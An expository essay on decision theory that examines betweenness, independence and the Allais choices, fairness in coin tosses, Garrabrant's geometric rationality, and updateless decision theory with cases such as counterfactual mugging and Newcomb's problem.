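Suppose the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2 as before, "nothing" has a weight of 12, and the other two prizes each have a weight of 1. P1 then scores 1 and Q1 scores 1.09/1.11 = 0.982, while P2 scores 0.11/10.79 = 0.010 and Q2 scores 0.20/10.90 = 0.018. The agent therefore prefers P1 to Q1 and Q2 to P2, which are the Allais choices. Lotteries with the same score v lie on a straight line of slope 1 + 11v, which is 12 at P1 and about 1.1 at P2.

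The risk-weighted rule makes the same choices but fails betweenness. With r(p) = p², a sure prize of utility 1 and a ticket with a 50% chance of utility 4 both score 1. A fair coin toss between the two gives at least utility 1 with probability 0.75 and utility 4 with probability 0.25. It scores 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers either option to the coin toss.

With r(p) = √p, the agent prefers to toss the coin. A sure prize of utility 1 and a 25% chance of utility 2 both score 1, but an equal mixture of them scores √0.625 + √0.125 ≈ 1.14. Mixing two lotteries averages the chances that go into r, so an agent indifferent between them never gains from mixing when r curves upward and never loses when r curves downward.

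### Solving a tree branch by branch

Gul and Lantto's Theorem 2 concerns agents that are dynamically consistent, have continuous preferences, and prefer lotteries that shift probability towards larger prizes. For such an agent, the following conditions are equivalent:

- its preferences satisfy betweenness;
- it satisfies weak separability;
- it can solve a tree branch by branch, in the sense that combining parts of best plans always gives another best plan;
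- in each tree it maximises the expected value of some utility function, which may differ from tree to tree.

Gul and Lantto illustrate the third condition with a commuter planning how to get to work on Monday. The commuter finds two plans best: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If the commuter can choose separately for each kind of weather, then driving in the rain and walking in the sun is also best. Otherwise, the right choice for a rainy day depends on the choice for a sunny one.

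A small tree shows how weak separability leads to betweenness. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. It can take A now or wait. If it waits, it gets a choice between A and B with probability p, and otherwise receives B.

1. The agent has three possible plans. Taking A now gives A, waiting and then choosing B gives B, and waiting and then choosing A gives the mixture pA + (1 − p)B.
2. Suppose A and B are the best of these three lotteries. At the later choice point, A is still available, and the only other option is B, which was also available at the start.
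3. By weak separability, A is acceptable at that point. The plan to wait and then choose A is therefore also a best plan, so the mixture is as good as A.

The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² breaks this rule when A is its sure prize, B is its ticket and p is one half. If it waits, it must turn down the sure prize at the choice point, even though it liked the prize and the ticket equally at the start. Taking the prize would leave it with the mixture that scores 0.75.

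So the mixture cannot be worse than its parts, but it could still be better. Suppose the agent's favourite among all the mixtures of A and B is M, which gives A with probability m. If there are several favourites, let M be the one with the smallest m. In a modified tree, waiting leads with probability m to a choice between A and M, and otherwise to B. Waiting and then choosing A produces M, the best lottery available. But M is also on offer at the choice point, so by weak separability the agent may choose it there. That would give A with probability m², so some favourite would have a smaller chance of A than M has, which contradicts the definition of M. A dynamically consistent agent that strictly prefers to randomise must therefore sometimes refuse to randomise again when it gets the chance.

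The fourth condition makes betweenness useful in practice. If the weighted-utility agent knows that its best plan scores v, it can give each prize x the utility w(x) × [u(x) − v] and fold back the tree like an expected utility maximiser.

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million | Keep | Swap for ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Allais tree (v = 1) | −12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Second Allais tree (v = 0.018) | −0.22 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.78 |

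The agent keeps the million in the first tree and swaps it in the second, as it planned. But it needs to know v before it has solved the tree. Gul and Lantto suggest guessing a value halfway between the worst and best prizes and checking whether any available lottery is at least that good. Each guess halves the remaining range. For prizes between nothing and $5 million, ten guesses are enough to find a lottery within about $4,900 of the best one, measured by the sure amount the agent finds equally good.

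Gul and Lantto describe this method for a list of lotteries, but it also works for a tree, because the agent can check each guess by ordinary folding back. In a tree with 30 separate choice points and two options at each, ten guesses take 300 comparisons, while the agent would otherwise have over a billion plans to consider. This is a strong practical argument for betweenness, at least for agents with limited computing time.

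An agent that satisfies betweenness still needs resolve. The weighted-utility agent values ℓ alone at only 0.91, against 1 for the million. If it judged each act only by what could still happen, it would abandon its plan to swap in the second tree, and an exploiter could charge it for this. Weak separability does not apply here, because ℓ by itself was not available at the start.

In 1990, Gul and Lantto thought the evidence on whether people satisfy betweenness was inconclusive. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied the Allais choices and their scaled-down variant together across a range of parameters in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. They found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains, so straight indifference curves with varying slopes probably do not describe people well either.

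### The parent and the coin

Machina gives the example of a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either one outright. This violates betweenness, because she prefers the coin toss to both of the outcomes it mixes.

Suppose Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she judged her options only by what could still happen, she would have to agree, and agree again after every later toss, so she would never hand over the treat. She would even pay a small fee for each toss. In Machina's story, the mother refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

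Bradley and Stefánsson explain why this refusal is reasonable. If the mother tosses again whenever Benjamin loses the first toss, his overall chance of getting the treat is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and Abigail's is 1/4. A second toss would therefore remove the equal chances that made the first one worthwhile.

The mother also cannot solve her problem branch by branch. "Abigail if heads, Benjamin if tails" and "Benjamin if heads, Abigail if tails" are both best plans. But combining the heads part of the first with the tails part of the second gives "Abigail either way", which is not a best plan because it gives Benjamin no chance.

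The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to criticise utilitarianism. A planner can give a good to one person, give it to another, or toss a coin to decide. If the planner cares equally about both people, the outcome is equally good however the coin lands. A widely accepted principle called state dominance then implies that all three options are equally good. Diamond thought that society should prefer the coin because it gives both people a chance.

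A variation by Bradley and Stefánsson sharpens the conflict. The planner can give the good to one person, or toss a coin between two others, with the winner also suffering a small loss. Whichever way the coin lands, the outcome is slightly worse than if the first person had received the good. A planner who wants to spread the chances may still choose the coin toss, but will then be tempted to ignore the result and give the good to the first person instead. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the two people in the draw have already benefited from having a chance, and that going back on the result would take that benefit away.

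The conflict also arises when the good can be divided. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, consider someone who finds $8 for themselves and $5 for another person at least as good as $7 each. Now suppose a fair coin decides between one of these divisions and a third, in which the first person gets $1,000 and the other gets nothing. The first person may now strictly prefer that the coin toss include $7 each rather than the $8 and $5 division, because the other person does so badly if the coin lands the other way. This preference violates even a version of independence restricted to fair coins.

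Fudenberg and Levine distinguish fairness in people's chances from fairness in outcomes. For example, a person's utility might be √m + √y, where m is their own income and y is someone else's. A coin toss that gives $1 to one of them and nothing to the other has an expected utility of 1, the same as giving $1 to either for certain. If the person applies the formula to average incomes instead, the toss scores √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, so they prefer it. But they give the same score to a toss in which both people win $1 or both get nothing, although many people might prefer that toss because both get the same amount. Fudenberg and Levine find that preferences can reflect both kinds of fairness, but only if a person's attitude to their own gambles also depends on what happens to others.

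Gul and Lantto set the mother's case aside because it concerns fairness and an indivisible prize, which they consider less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty. This is reasonable for an investor choosing between lotteries over money, but an agent that acts for several people cannot set fairness aside so easily. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) notes that people in experiments often choose mixtures of lotteries, but finds that under 15% of observations fit a strict preference for mixing. The other explanations Adeney considers are noise and people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

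### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued in 2022 that an agent representing several parties can reasonably take a geometric average of their expected utilities. For two equally weighted parties, this average is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so the agent can compare options by the product alone. Randomising can help because the agent calculates each party's expected utility before multiplying. If each child gets utility 1 from the treat and 0 otherwise, giving it to Abigail with probability q scores q × (1 − q). This is highest at q = 1/2 and zero if either child gets the treat for certain.

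Garrabrant's main example is a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is so much stronger that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would suit him far better than either city and be about as good as Boston for Alice. The couple will move to California if he gets the offer. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole already gives Bob so much.

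In this story, Alice could assign a utility of 4 to Atlanta and 3 to both Boston and California, while Bob could assign 2 to Atlanta, 4 to Boston and 20 to California.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Boston | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3.2 | 16.4 | 52.48 | 19.6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 3 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 19.8 |

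The product is higher for Boston than for Atlanta when the two are compared alone, but lower when each is combined with the same 80% chance of California. Choosing by the product therefore violates independence. The sum is higher for Boston in both cases. Garrabrant holds that the couple will keep to their plan if Bob gets no offer, because they still take the California possibility into account, as an updateless agent would.

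One weakness of the geometric average is that it depends on where each person's utility scale starts. Adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities does not change his preferences between lotteries, but it makes Atlanta better than Boston, by 48 to 42. The couple therefore needs a meaningful zero for each person, such as what happens if they fail to agree. A sum has a similar problem with units, since doubling Bob's utilities doubles his influence.

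Two AI systems that are considering a merger face a related problem. Suppose one wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and each needs at least 60% of the available resources to achieve anything. If they create a new system that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will normally devote all the resources to one goal. If they can work out that this will be staples, the paperclip system will refuse to merge. Both might accept a new system that prefers an even chance of each goal to certainty of either. But they could also toss a coin they both trust and then build a system that maximises the winner's utility. This system would satisfy independence, because the coin toss would happen before it was built.

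### Two replies from expected utility theory

Critics of geometric averaging often appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's own preferences also satisfy them, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

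W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to choices. The reason is that the group's expected utility and the members' expected utilities are all linear in the probabilities. Because the group's depends only on the members', it can combine them only by weighting and adding. A weighted sum can never make a coin toss better than both of its possible results. Critics conclude that the geometric average is a bargaining rule or a method of collective decision, and that calling it a preference is misleading.

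The theorem shows that the mother must give something up if the children care only about getting the treat. However, it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Diamond and Garrabrant deny, so it cannot settle whether the group should. Respect for the members' wishes does not settle it either, because if all utilities are positive, the geometric average rises whenever one person's expected utility rises and nobody else's falls. Alice and Bob could still find something they both prefer if Bob could efficiently compensate Alice for moving to Boston, but Garrabrant assumes that he cannot.

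Another reply is that the couple has an ordinary utility function that depends on the facts. For example, it might follow Bob's utilities if he gets the offer and Alice's if he does not. The couple would then choose California or Atlanta, as planned, without violating independence.

This reply works for a single gamble but fails when the probability changes. If the chance of an offer is s, the product for the Atlanta plan exceeds the product for the Boston plan by −4 + 22s − 18s². The difference is positive when s is between 2/9 and 1, and negative when s is below 2/9. With a 10% chance of an offer, the couple would therefore plan to move to Boston if the offer fell through. A utility function that depends only on the city and on whether Bob got the offer must rank Atlanta and Boston the same way at 10% and at 80%. To represent the couple's preferences, the outcome would have to include how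 likely the offer had been.

### Can a new description restore independence?

A defender of independence can redescribe the mother's outcomes in the same way. When Benjamin loses the toss, he gets "nothing, after a fair draw", which differs from "nothing, because his mother chose Abigail". Suppose the mother assigns utility 1 to handing over the treat without a draw and 1.1 to handing it over after a fair draw. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.1, so she maximises expected utility by choosing it. This description also explains why she refuses to toss again, since overturning the first result would make the draw unfair.

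This is legitimate if the description records something she cares about and she applies it consistently. For instance, if she values fair draws, an observer can predict that she will avoid a biased coin. But she may think that a draw with 60:40 odds is less unfair than one with 99:1 odds, and then the description of each outcome has to include the odds that led to it.

If the description of an outcome can include the lottery it came from, no pattern of choice between lotteries can violate independence. Suppose a rule V gives each lottery L a score. We can describe each prize x in L as "x, from lottery L" and give it the utility V(L). Every prize in L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is V(L). Under this description, any agent that follows such a rule, including the risk-weighted agent and the geometric couple, maximises expected utility.

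In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. It seems rational to care whether a child was treated fairly, so the mother can distinguish the two kinds of "nothing". If it is rational to care about having turned down a sure million, the outcomes in the Allais choices differ and the choices do not violate independence. If it is not, the choices violate independence and the agent is irrational, so independence remains a requirement of rationality in both cases.

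The drawback is that someone has to decide which preferences are rational before applying the axiom. Broome used this to attack moderate Humeanism, the view that rationality requires preferences to be consistent but does not otherwise restrict what people may want. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humean view. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, and does not assess whether that description is legitimate. This lets a Humean use the agent's own concerns to define the outcomes. But independence then constrains choices only if the agent's concerns are settled before anyone looks at the choices they are supposed to explain.

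Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes in Diamond's case or to reject state dominance, but they think past chances matter there because the people in the draw still benefit from having had them. They do not extend this reasoning to the Allais trees. After a low ticket in either tree, the agent can still remove all risk by keeping the million, whatever the other tickets would have paid. Someone who wants to avoid risk or regret should therefore plan to keep it in both trees, even if they would choose Q2 over P2 in a single draw. Planning this way gives up reduction and keeps separability.

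If the 80% chance of California was still worth something to Bob after he and Alice ended up with Atlanta, then "Atlanta, after a good chance of California" is a better outcome for him than plain Atlanta, and Broome's test allows the couple to treat it as better. If the chance was worth nothing to him by then, the couple is asking him to accept the city he likes less in return for a benefit he never received.

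## Updateless decision theory

In the decision trees so far, the probabilities of chance events do not depend on the agent's plan, but some environments respond to the plan. For example, a driver who can read a stranded stranger's intentions may offer a lift only if the stranger plans to pay for it later. Updateless decision theory covers both kinds of environment. The agent chooses a whole policy using its prior beliefs, the probabilities it would assign before observing anything, and then does what the policy specifies for whatever it has observed. It may therefore pay for a benefit that it already knows it will not receive. An updateless agent can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although some writers conclude that updateless agents violate the independence axiom.

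### The procedure

The computer engineer Wei Dai developed the theory in 2009 and 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of the improved version, known as UDT1.1, which has five steps:

1. List every map f from possible observations to acts. Each map is like a lookup table with one entry for everything the agent might observe.
2. For each map, use the prior to work out M(f, E), the probability that the world would have the history E if the agent followed that map.
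3. Give each map the score EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), adding up over all the histories, where U is the agent's utility function.
4. Pick the map with the highest score.
5. Find the entry for the actual observation, and do what it specifies.

The agent remembers and accepts what it has seen, but uses it only at the last step, to find the right entry in the table.

In an ordinary environment, this procedure reproduces ordinary learning. Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose q is its entry for the case where the first ball was red. That case has a prior probability of 1/2, and four of the nine remaining balls are then red, so the entry adds

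1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the score of the whole map. This is highest at q = 4/9, which is also the answer of an agent that updates on the first ball. The factor of 1/2 makes no difference because q has no effect on what happens if the first ball is white.

Dai's first version, UDT1, used the prior to score each act available after the actual observation, without comparing complete maps from observations to acts. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, describes a case where this method fails. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result.

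Suppose the agent thinks that it would choose $20 after the other result with probability s, whatever it chooses now. Choosing $20 is worth 20s and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − s), so it chooses $10 if s is below one third. Machina's formula for resolute agents has the same gap. UDT1.1 instead compares the four complete maps, of which one is worth $20, one is worth $10 and two are worth nothing, so it always chooses $20.

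### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's March 2009 forum post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent x dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the game and asks for the $100.

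An agent that judges each act by what can still happen refuses, however large the prize x is, because paying now would lose $100 for nothing. An updateless agent compares the policies "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked" by their prospects before the coin toss. The first gives an even chance of losing $100 or gaining x, and the second gives no gain or loss. Which policy is better depends on how the agent evaluates lotteries.

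| Rule | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Pays if x is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear in money | ½x − 50 | 0 | $100 |
| Expected utility, logarithm of wealth, starting with $1,000 | ½ ln 900 + ½ ln(1,000 + x) | ln 1,000 | $111.11 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², utility linear in money | −100 + ¼(x + 100) | 0 | $300 |

For the logarithmic agent, paying is better when 900 × (1,000 + x) exceeds 1,000 × 1,000. The risk-weighted agent is certain of at least −$100 and gives a weight of only 0.25 to its 50% chance of moving up from there to x.

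With a prize of $200, the first two agents pay and the third refuses. Paying scores 50 for the linear agent and −25 for the risk-weighted one. Whether an updateless agent pays therefore depends on its rule for ranking lotteries, since being updateless determines only which lotteries it compares.

Nesov's version had a prize of $10,000, which makes paying attractive even if Omega is a poor predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q whatever the agent's policy, paying raises the chance of the prize after heads from 1 − q to q. An agent whose utility is linear in money therefore pays when (2q − 1)x is more than $100, where x is the prize. For a prize of $10,000, q only needs to be above 0.505, but for a prize of $200 it has to be above 0.75.

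An environment can also respond to an agent's policy without containing a perfect predictor. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt down Bob if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 if he steals and another 30 if she retaliates. Bob always steals from people who let thefts go, but steals from people who retaliate only 5% of the time. Alice therefore loses 10 if her policy is to let thefts go, but only 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average if her policy is to retaliate. An updateless Alice retaliates if Bob does steal, although by then it only adds to her losses. If Bob stole from people who retaliate more than a quarter of the time, retaliating would be the worse policy.

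Standard game theory rules out Alice's policy by requiring each player's plan to be the best from every later point onwards, a condition called subgame perfection. Updateless decision theory drops that condition.

### From Dai's posts to policy-based causal theories

The theory grew partly out of doubts about the independence axiom. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalls asking in 2009 whether the axiom makes sense for agents that are unsure where or when they are, such as one that may be one of several copies. Nesov replied that the difficulty extended to more general kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up the theory in a post two months later. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

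Dai treats the agent as a computer program, S, that receives an input and has to return an output, and the physical world as a larger program that runs S. Choosing an output for S settles what happens everywhere that S runs on that input, and in any other program that always gives the same output. Omega's prediction is one such place, so the agent doesn't have to treat the prediction as fixed when deciding what to do.

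The post also leaves open how the agent should combine its preferences about different possible worlds. If what it wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, it can use a probability for each world and a utility function within each. More generally, its utility function can apply to the whole list of world histories. For example, an agent that values a list by its worst history would refuse to pay Omega, however large the prize, because the worst history is −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses. If the worlds are just the two results of the coin, this agent violates independence.

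Dai used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics too, but called this a "temporary placeholder". In the comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he says the problem remains open as far as he knows.

Updateless decision theory is closely related to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017 and whose best-known application is Newcomb's problem. In one version, a psychologist offers someone $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1 million in that person's bank account if he predicted they would refuse the $1,000, and nothing if he predicted they would accept. His predictions are almost always right.

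Causal decision theory compares acts by what they cause. Nothing the person does now can change the bank balance, so causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000. Functional decision theory considers what would happen if the person's decision procedure, regarded as a mathematical function, gave a different result. The psychologist's prediction would then change too, so functional decision theory recommends refusing the money.

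Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, objects that this requires reasoning from logical impossibilities. If the function returns "refuse", the claim that it returns "accept" is a logical falsehood, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The agent could therefore "prove" that accepting would be worth any amount. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, not a philosophical one. Dai's theory also faces it at step 2, where the agent relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" to work out the consequences of maps it will not follow. The difficulty is hidden in Nesov's case because the game's description already includes how Omega would respond to each policy.

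Barnett's alternative, policy-based causal decision theory, uses only causal links between physical things. The agent considers a change to the earliest physical system that implements its decision procedure, such as its original source code, and works out the effects. That system causes both the psychologist's prediction and the agent's later act, so Barnett's agent also refuses the $1,000.

The two approaches can give different recommendations to agents with identical programs. Suppose two such agents must each choose whether to cooperate. Each would do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. If two students copied the program from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the common cause of both agents' choices, and Barnett's theory recommends cooperating. If the students invented the same program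 separately, neither program causes what the other agent does, and the theory recommends not cooperating. Functional decision theory treats the two cases alike because the function is the same in both.

### Following a plan that nobody made

A resolute agent needs a plan it has already adopted. In counterfactual mugging it has none, because it first hears about the game after the coin has landed. If its decision tree starts at that moment, it faces a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have had the highest expected utility under its prior, even if it never adopted that policy beforehand.

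More conventional agents would commit to paying if they could do so early enough, but they differ about when it is too late. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case in which Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent. A causal decision theorist would commit before the scan, because the commitment would then affect the prediction, but would refuse to commit after it, even if the coin had not yet landed. An evidential decision theorist, who treats an act as evidence about everything correlated with it, would commit at any time before learning how the coin landed. An updateless agent is meant to act as though it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

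This also helps with surprises in ordinary decision trees. A resolute agent treats an offer it did not foresee, such as the trader's second exchange after a low ticket, as a new tree, and so can end up paying both fees. An updateless agent with the same risk-weighted preferences chooses its response as part of a policy for all hundred tickets, so it declines the offer, as an agent using Machina's formula would.

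However, an agent that follows the best policy now may not have done so in the past. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who registered last year gets a $100 discount. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. The agent can't remember whether it registered, but thinks it did with probability p. The expected gain from joining is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so the agent should join only if p is at least one half.

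Barnett's theory gives this answer if the policy covers only the present choice. If the policy also covers last year's registration, and the agent assumes that it followed the policy, the theory recommends joining whatever p is. Barnett argues that the agent's real uncertainty about what it did rules out this second description. That seems right for the gym, but it means someone has to decide which acts belong to the policy before the theory can recommend anything.

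Updateless theories differ in how much evidence the agent should ignore. Barnett's agent disregards only what it has observed since the system that implements its policy came into being. If Omega tossed the coin before anyone wrote the agent's code, this agent would presumably treat the result as settled and refuse to pay. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a theory that evaluates policies using the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence at all. An agent that follows it would pay even if the coin was tossed before its code was written. Barnett doubts that there is a good reason to set aside so much evidence, and thinks that Newcomb's problem calls only for reasoning from an earlier time.

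### Does paying violate independence?

The argument that updateless decision theory violates independence uses three outcomes: losing $100 (P), losing nothing (N) and winning Omega's prize (M). The agent prefers N to P. But it also prefers an even chance of P and M to an even chance of N and M, since it pays. Mixing in M has reversed its preference, which independence forbids.

The argument wrongly treats refusing as an even chance of N and M, because Omega gives nothing after heads to an agent that refuses. The argument holds the prize fixed, but the prize depends on what the agent would do after tails.

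For an agent with linear utility and a prize of $200, there are four lotteries to consider. Their expected utilities are:

| | Nothing after heads | $200 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lose nothing after tails | 0 | 100 |
| Lose $100 after tails | −50 | 50 |

Independence applies within each column, where the result after heads is the same. In both columns, the agent prefers to lose nothing, as the axiom requires. Omega's game offers only the top-left lottery, worth 0, and the bottom-right lottery, worth 50. These differ after heads as well as after tails, so preferring the bottom-right lottery does not conflict with preferring N to P.

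An updateless agent that maximises expected utility ranks every lottery by the average of a fixed utility function, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

Updateless decision theory gives up separability instead. Suppose a stranger with no interest in predictions asks the same agent for $100. As with Omega after tails, the agent can either lose $100 or lose nothing, but it refuses the stranger and pays Omega. Its choice therefore depends on more than what can still happen. The prize after heads also depends on the agent's act, but counting it among the act's consequences would make separability cover outcomes that can no longer occur, since the agent knows that the coin landed tails.

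Paying after tails is consistent with the proof that an expected utility maximiser's best plan continues in the best way after every branch. The proof assumes that one branch of a plan can be changed without affecting the others. Here, changing "pay" to "refuse" after tails gains $100 on that branch but loses $200 after heads. The plan's expected utility is still an average over its branches, but the agent can't choose what happens on each branch separately.

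In Hammond's trees, the options and outcomes that follow each chance branch do not depend on what the agent does elsewhere, so games like this one are excluded. An updateless expected utility maximiser acts the same in those trees as one that updates. It violates separability only when the environment responds to its policy.

*On The Independence Axiom* treats rejecting updating and independence as essentially the same step. A commenter replied that an agent following a good policy still obeys independence when it chooses the policy. The commenter is right about agents that maximise expected utility, but in general an agent can update or not, and obey independence or not, in any combination. In the table below, the agents have linear utility for money in Omega's game and the usual utilities of 0, 1 and 2 in the first Allais tree.

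| Agent | Omega's prize is $200 | Omega's prize is $400 | First Allais tree | Satisfies independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating, expected utility | Refuses | Refuses | Swaps, as planned | Yes |
| Updateless, expected utility | Pays | Pays | Swaps, as planned | Yes |
| Updating, risk-weighted | Refuses | Refuses | Plans to keep, then swaps | No |
| Updateless, risk-weighted | Refuses | Pays | Keeps, as planned | No |

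The risk-weighted agents violate independence because of the function r, whether or not they update.

### Do the arguments for independence assume updating?

Garrabrant made a stronger claim in a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. He thinks updateless agents have no good reason to satisfy independence, though not that they must violate it. As far as he knows, every argument for maximising expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possibilities once it has observed that they did not happen. An updateless agent still cares about them. It could start with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, work out which lottery each policy produces, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest.

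Garrabrant adds that anyone who accepts the usual arguments for independence should probably also accept the arguments for updating. They would then want to replace their own decision procedure, since an agent that updates would rather have committed in advance to paying Omega.

He is largely right about the arguments based on decision trees. Hammond's proof and Gustafsson's money pump for independence both rely on separability, and an agent that violates independence avoids free information only because it expects to decide again after receiving it.

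Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility looks like an exception, because it concerns whole policies. As *On The Independence Axiom* describes it, a perfectly rational "genie" compares every possible lookup table and selects the one that best satisfies someone's preferences. Fallenstein argues that if one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive, the genie should find it more attractive before seeing the result. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts that independence is almost trivially true for such a genie, and objects only that real agents live in time.

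That is too large a concession. A genie could rank lookup tables by the risk-weighted rule, and in the first Allais tree it would choose "keep", valuing it at 1 against 0.9901 for swapping. Learning that the ticket is low would make swapping look better, and learning that it is high would make no difference. The genie therefore violates Fallenstein's principle, but only if it judges the options after the news by the remaining tickets alone. Judging them that way assumes separability, so Garrabrant's point still applies.

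An agent can pay Omega without having a reason to violate independence. It considers the heads branch because its policy after tails affects what happens there. In the Allais tree, nothing the agent does with a low ticket affects what the other 89 tickets pay. So one can hold that agents should consider every branch their policy affects, and still think it is a mistake to care about branches their policy doesn't affect. Garrabrant's argument removes a reason to satisfy independence, but a reason to violate it has to come from elsewhere, such as caution about risk or a concern for fairness.

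Another reply is that an updateless agent must already satisfy independence, because otherwise it would not carry out its plans. But an agent can violate independence and still carry out its best plan, as resolute agents do.

### What a single choice has to be consistent with

Nesov questions whether the axioms apply to an updateless agent at all. Independence and transitivity require an agent's different choices to be consistent with each other, but an updateless agent makes only one choice, of a policy from a single set of policies. We can ask what it would have chosen if most of those policies had been unavailable, but it would then have to take account of the change in its options, which is a kind of updating that it does not actually do. On this view, there is no particular reason for its preferences to take the form of expected utility.

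The Allais choices show how much this can matter. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² will choose between P1 and Q1 or between P2 and Q2. If it updates on the coin, it takes P1 in the first case and Q2 in the second, as usual. An updateless agent with the same preferences chooses a policy for both cases before the toss:

| Policy | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Score |
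|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.555 | 0 | 0.3080 |
| Q1 and Q2 | 0.545 | 0.10 | 0.3070 |
| P1 and Q2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3050 |
| Q1 and P2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3050 |

It takes the safer lottery in both cases, so it never makes the Allais choices. To tell whether an updateless agent will show the Allais pattern, we therefore need to know both the function r and what other choices the agent's prior allowed for. *On The Independence Axiom* presents the Allais choices and updateless decision theory as supporting the same conclusion, but a thoroughly updateless agent might not make those choices.

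The same calculation explains why Gustafsson's coin tree does not trap this agent. The tree offers the same lotteries for a fee of 0.005 per exchange. The updateless agent pays to exchange Q1 for P1, which it wants to do, and declines to exchange P2 for Q2.

Nesov's argument has limits, however, because the axioms can apply to the rule chosen for an agent even if the agent will only ever make one choice. In McAllister's statement of the procedure, the agent needs a utility function before it can score any map, and a designer could run the same procedure with many priors and sets of maps. Someone choosing a utility function or another rule for such an agent has to consider how the agent would behave with all of those priors and sets of maps. Hammond defends his use of every possible tree in much the same way.

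Nesov also thinks coherence matters. In his view, expected utility theory assumes updating without justification, and updatelessness has no account of how different choices should fit together. Because he regards both as incomplete, he thinks neither can refute the other in its present form. Garrabrant largely agrees and finds it odd that updateless theories use expected utility at all, but he does not claim to have a finished alternative.

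### Is paying a mistake once the coin has landed?

The most common objection to updateless decision theory is that the agent gives up $100 for the sake of a possibility it knows is not actual. The agent knows the coin landed tails. It will get nothing for paying, and *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that nothing else in reality will change as a result.

Barnett accepts that the agent should pay, but finds no compelling argument for it in this case alone. Barnett supports paying with Derek Parfit's example of a hitchhiker who is stranded in the desert and cannot lie convincingly. A driver will rescue him only if he will pay a reward once he is home. A hitchhiker who decides again on arrival would keep the money, so the driver leaves him behind. An updateless hitchhiker survives because he would pay, and the driver therefore rescues him.

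The hitchhiker case is a good reason to care about policies, but it differs from Omega's coin toss. The hitchhiker pays for a rescue that has actually happened. If everyone in his position is either a payer who has lost some money or a non-payer who was left in the desert, the payers are better off. Someone who pays Omega after tails has received nothing and never will. A person could therefore think it rational to pay the driver but irrational to pay Omega.

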